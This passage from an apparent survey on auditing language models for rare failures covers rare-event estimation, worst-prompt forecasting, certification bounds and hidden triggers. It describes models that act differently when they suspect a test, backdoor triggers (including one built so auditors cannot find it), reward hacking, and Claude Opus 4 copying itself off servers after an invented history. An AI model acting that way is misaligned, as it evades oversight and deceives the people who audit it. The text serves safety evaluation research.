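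*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* alters the model's weights instead. It trains a copy to make the event more likely, using a smooth substitute score that doesn't require examples of the event. A penalty on divergence from the original model keeps the importance weights from becoming too uneven. When the event was the appearance of certain tokens in the output, with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. Its errors were still sizeable. On GPT-2, for events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, 95% of estimates from 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged across events. In the same paper's tests, the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores responses through a series of local changes, found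 no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

Both reweighting methods fix the prompt and need token probabilities. RARETRAP, introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), varies the prompt instead and needs only the responses. It turns random vectors into prompts by picking the nearest tokens in another model's embedding space. It then moves in stages towards prompts that cause more extreme behaviour, sometimes with as few as 200 runs of the target.

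| Method | What varies | Event | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton's estimators | Prompt | One chosen next token | Transformers with one, two and four layers |
| Angell and colleagues' steered copies | Response to one prompt | Harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination | Small chat models, such as Llama-3.1-8B |
| Iterative Unalignment | Response to one prompt | More than 300 events with known reference probabilities | GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 |
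| RARETRAP | Prompt | Very long or repetitive answers | Ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

RARETRAP works on the largest models partly because answer length can rise gradually, giving each stage something to improve, whereas a hidden password offers no such stages. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities depend on an artificial distribution of prompts, so they don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

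None of these methods alone gives a failure rate for real use. Estimating that rate requires averaging over the prompts people actually send, and a single prompt is a poor guide to the average. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer that has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. These probabilities differ between prompts even if every sampled response is harmless, and a larger set of prompts is likely to include one with a higher probability than any in the tested set.

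Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method converts each prompt's probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score often approaches a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The result is a power law,

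$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where the fit determines the positive constants $C$ and $k$.

For example, suppose $-\log Q$ is 20 for one prompt in 100 and 10 for one in 1,000. The forecast halves it again with every tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | $-\log Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability of about the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.007 |
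| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.08 |

Sampling one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss the failure, even though the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce it about once in 12 tries.

The main experiments used prompts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used an extreme-value method to forecast, from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method also underestimated the risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the log-normal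 method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes a single run per prompt. In a smaller test with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half. Estimates that need less compute, like those of Angell and colleagues, could make such tests more practical.

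The experiments covered increases in scale of up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an increase of six. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so an auditor can't improve the fit by adding a prompt that an optimizer found. The forecast also wouldn't account for behaviour triggered by a password that none of the tested prompts contained, since it only continues the trend among prompts without the password.

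Replaying real conversations avoids the need to invent a distribution. In the OpenAI study that had a new model continue its predecessor's chats, Williams and colleagues compared predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour 60 times. The rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, which was predicted to occur in 1.7 per 100,000 responses but occurred in 35.2. For that model, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were better for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. The team treated about 3 in 100,000 as the lowest rate at which it could detect a new misbehaviour, so failures as rare as one in a million are still too rare to detect.

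### Whether the search forced the failure

A prompt that works every time still doesn't show whether the model misbehaved or the search made it misbehave. Real tokens can force outputs too, though less efficiently than free input vectors, so enough optimization may make any model output almost anything. If one bad context were enough to call a model misaligned, every model would count as misaligned and the label wouldn't distinguish between them.

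One proposal is to count only plausible inputs, usually by setting a limit on cross-entropy. This excludes strings of fragments, but it is a poor way to separate genuine inputs from adversarial ones. Many jailbreaks are fluent stories or role-playing instructions, and genuine inputs can look strange because software agents read random identifiers, encoded data and error logs.

A message can also have a low average cross-entropy even though part of it is implausible. If a 100-token message has a cross-entropy of 3 and someone adds a ten-token password with a cross-entropy of 12, the average over the whole message rises only to 3.8, well within ContextBench's limit of 9.

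Fluency also doesn't make a prompt likely to occur. At a cross-entropy of 3 nats per token, a particular 20-token message has a probability of $e^{-60}$, or about $10^{-26}$, so it's very unlikely that anyone will ever send exactly that text. How often the failure occurs depends on the total probability of all the messages that would cause it. An auditor can get a rough sense of this by rewording the prompt in many ordinary ways and counting how many versions still cause the failure.

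Another proposal is to judge a model by what it does after the first bad output. A model forced into a failure might correct itself or change the subject after one sentence. Under this proposal, a model misbehaves in the more serious sense if one bad output leads to another and it doesn't return to acceptable behaviour. An agent carrying out a plan to take control would meet this test, but a model that repeats one forbidden sentence would not.

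But a strong jailbreak can also start a long run of bad behaviour, and so can an invented history, like the one that led Claude Opus 4 to go on copying itself out of the company's servers. Persistence alone can't separate these cases from misbehaviour that the model starts by itself. A better definition might also require that the model gets into the bad behaviour without an adversary's help. Checking this, however, again requires a distribution of ordinary inputs, and nobody has an exact one.

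The distinction matters less for a public chatbot, since attackers can send it any text and a forced failure is a security problem. It matters more for a company's internal agent that only trusted staff and software can reach, because a failure that takes thousands of optimization steps to find may never occur there, while one that an ordinary task triggers could occur on the first day of use.

### When the model suspects a test

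Another drawback of artificial prompts is that a model may recognize them as tests. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as possible tests. If it treats 950 of 1,000 cases as possible tests, only the other 50 can reveal the problem, and the auditor has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it treated all 1,000 as real, the chance would be over 99.99%. Tests can also overstate the problem, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction may do something it would refuse to do in a situation it treats as real.

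Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test far less often when continuing real chats than in traditional evaluations, and about as often as in actual use. A search that rewrites the prompt to raise a score can lose this advantage, so an auditor should check for signs of suspicion in the final rollouts as well as the starting ones. That check may be getting harder, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

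### What a failed search rules out

The more likely a search was to succeed if there was something to find, the more an auditor learns when it fails. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trigger. If a search that would find 90% of such triggers fails, that chance falls to about 1%. If the search would find only 5%, roughly EPO's success rate on ContextBench's one-token password, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

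Repeating the search helps if the earlier attempts were unlucky. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, sixty attempts will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. But EPO never found a password of two or three tokens, and more attempts of the same kind might never find one.

An exhaustive search can prove that no prompt in a set triggers the behaviour, but it is only practical when the set is small. With a vocabulary of 50,000, trying every token at one position takes 50,000 runs. If none of them triggers the behaviour under greedy decoding, changing that token alone cannot trigger it. Trying every pair of tokens at two positions takes 2.5 billion runs.

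#### Convex outer bounds

A relaxation can sometimes rule out failures across an infinite set of inputs. The relaxed problem includes every real input along with some impossible ones, so its highest score is at least as high as the highest real score. If the relaxed maximum is too low to count as a failure, no real input can produce one.

This argument requires the true maximum of the relaxed problem or a proven upper bound on it. Gradient ascent on a soft prompt provides neither, because it can stop at a local maximum. In a convex problem, by contrast, every local optimum is also a global one.

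In 2017, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used convex relaxation to certify image classifiers against small changes to a picture. Many units in such a network compute $z = \max(0, a)$ from an input $a$. Suppose the allowed changes to the picture keep $a$ between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Wong and Kolter replaced the exact rule with three inequalities,

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le \frac{u(a - l)}{u - l}.$$

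These constraints allow every value the unit can produce, plus a triangle of values it can't. Since they are all linear, the whole network becomes a linear program. Any valid solution to its dual, a companion problem, gives an upper bound on the score, so there is no need to find the exact maximum.

Take a tiny network whose input $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and whose score is

$$\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 0.5).$$

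The real maximum is 0.5, at $x = 0.5$. The relaxation allows the first unit to output as much as $(x+1)/2$, which raises the maximum to 0.75 at the same point. If a failure requires a score above 0.8, the bound proves that no input can cause one. With a threshold of 0.6 there is still no failing input, but this bound can't prove it. The gap comes from the first unit, whose output at the relaxed maximum is 0.75 instead of the correct 0.5, a defect of 0.25 in control terms. Collocation is meant to remove such defects, whereas an outer bound allows them and uses the highest score they could produce.

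Wong and Kolter also trained networks to tighten the bound. They proved that their handwritten-digit classifier would misclassify fewer than 5.8% of test images, even if an attacker could change every pixel by up to a tenth of its full range.

#### How far the guarantees reach

Useful bounds of this kind are much harder to obtain for a large language model. Attention multiplies activations together, and these products are harder to bound tightly than $\max(0, a)$. Any looseness in one layer's bounds also carries into the next. A certificate would also have to cover the random sampling of tokens and the rule or judge model used to classify a response as a failure.

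A deeper problem is that Wong and Kolter's certificates cover small changes to one picture, whereas an auditor wants to cover every message a user might send. A convex region that contains all the token embeddings also contains infinitely many vectors that match no token. Soft prompts are easy to search because they can use these vectors, but this also makes them a poor basis for a proof of safety. If some of these vectors can produce a harmful response, even a perfectly tight bound over the region can't rule that response out.

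The theorem of Bhargava and colleagues rules out some outputs for any prompt vectors up to a given length, but it applies only to a single attention layer. For whole language models, Eshra and colleagues cite recent work on probabilistic guarantees for a specified distribution of prompts or conversations. These guarantees don't depend on a search finding the worst prompt, but Eshra and colleagues note that the guarantees are too coarse for the rarest failures.

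### Triggers that sampling cannot reach

Low probability estimation could, in principle, detect a danger that searches miss and certificates don't rule out. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution wide enough to give every input it might meet in deployment some probability, however small. If an estimate based on the model's internals showed a real chance of catastrophic behaviour, the auditor would have a warning without finding the trigger.

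The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, recommends a series of posts by its former researcher David Matolcsi on the obstacles to its agenda. One obstacle is that rare features may not be independent. Suppose a model does something catastrophic when three features appear together, and each appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the features are independent, all three appear in 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is one in 5,000. The true rate depends on what people write, so the network's weights may not contain it. A possible reply is that auditors need only as much information about such patterns as the model contains, but it's unclear how to measure that information.

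A model that deliberately hides its trigger is a harder case. It could misbehave only when a prompt contains the two prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number that nobody can yet factor. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but an auditor couldn't find them to write the prompt. Any test distribution the auditor could build would give the factors a probability so close to zero that even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would be negligible. The model would still misbehave if someone later factored the number and put the factors in a prompt.

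A rough estimate might still be useful in training. If it is a smooth function of the weights, a developer can adjust the model to lower it, just as adversarial training uses the failures that a search finds. But the factoring trigger would contribute too little to the estimate to affect training much.

The method's successes so far are in much simpler systems. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes 2026 work that estimated rare outputs without sampling, sometimes more accurately than sampling could, but in wide networks with random weights. A researcher who had returned to ARC wrote in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a companion post about explaining what networks do, that the group had much clearer answers to most of the post's questions in 2026 than in 2025. The researcher called the new answers bolder and easier to falsify, though not necessarily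 more comforting.
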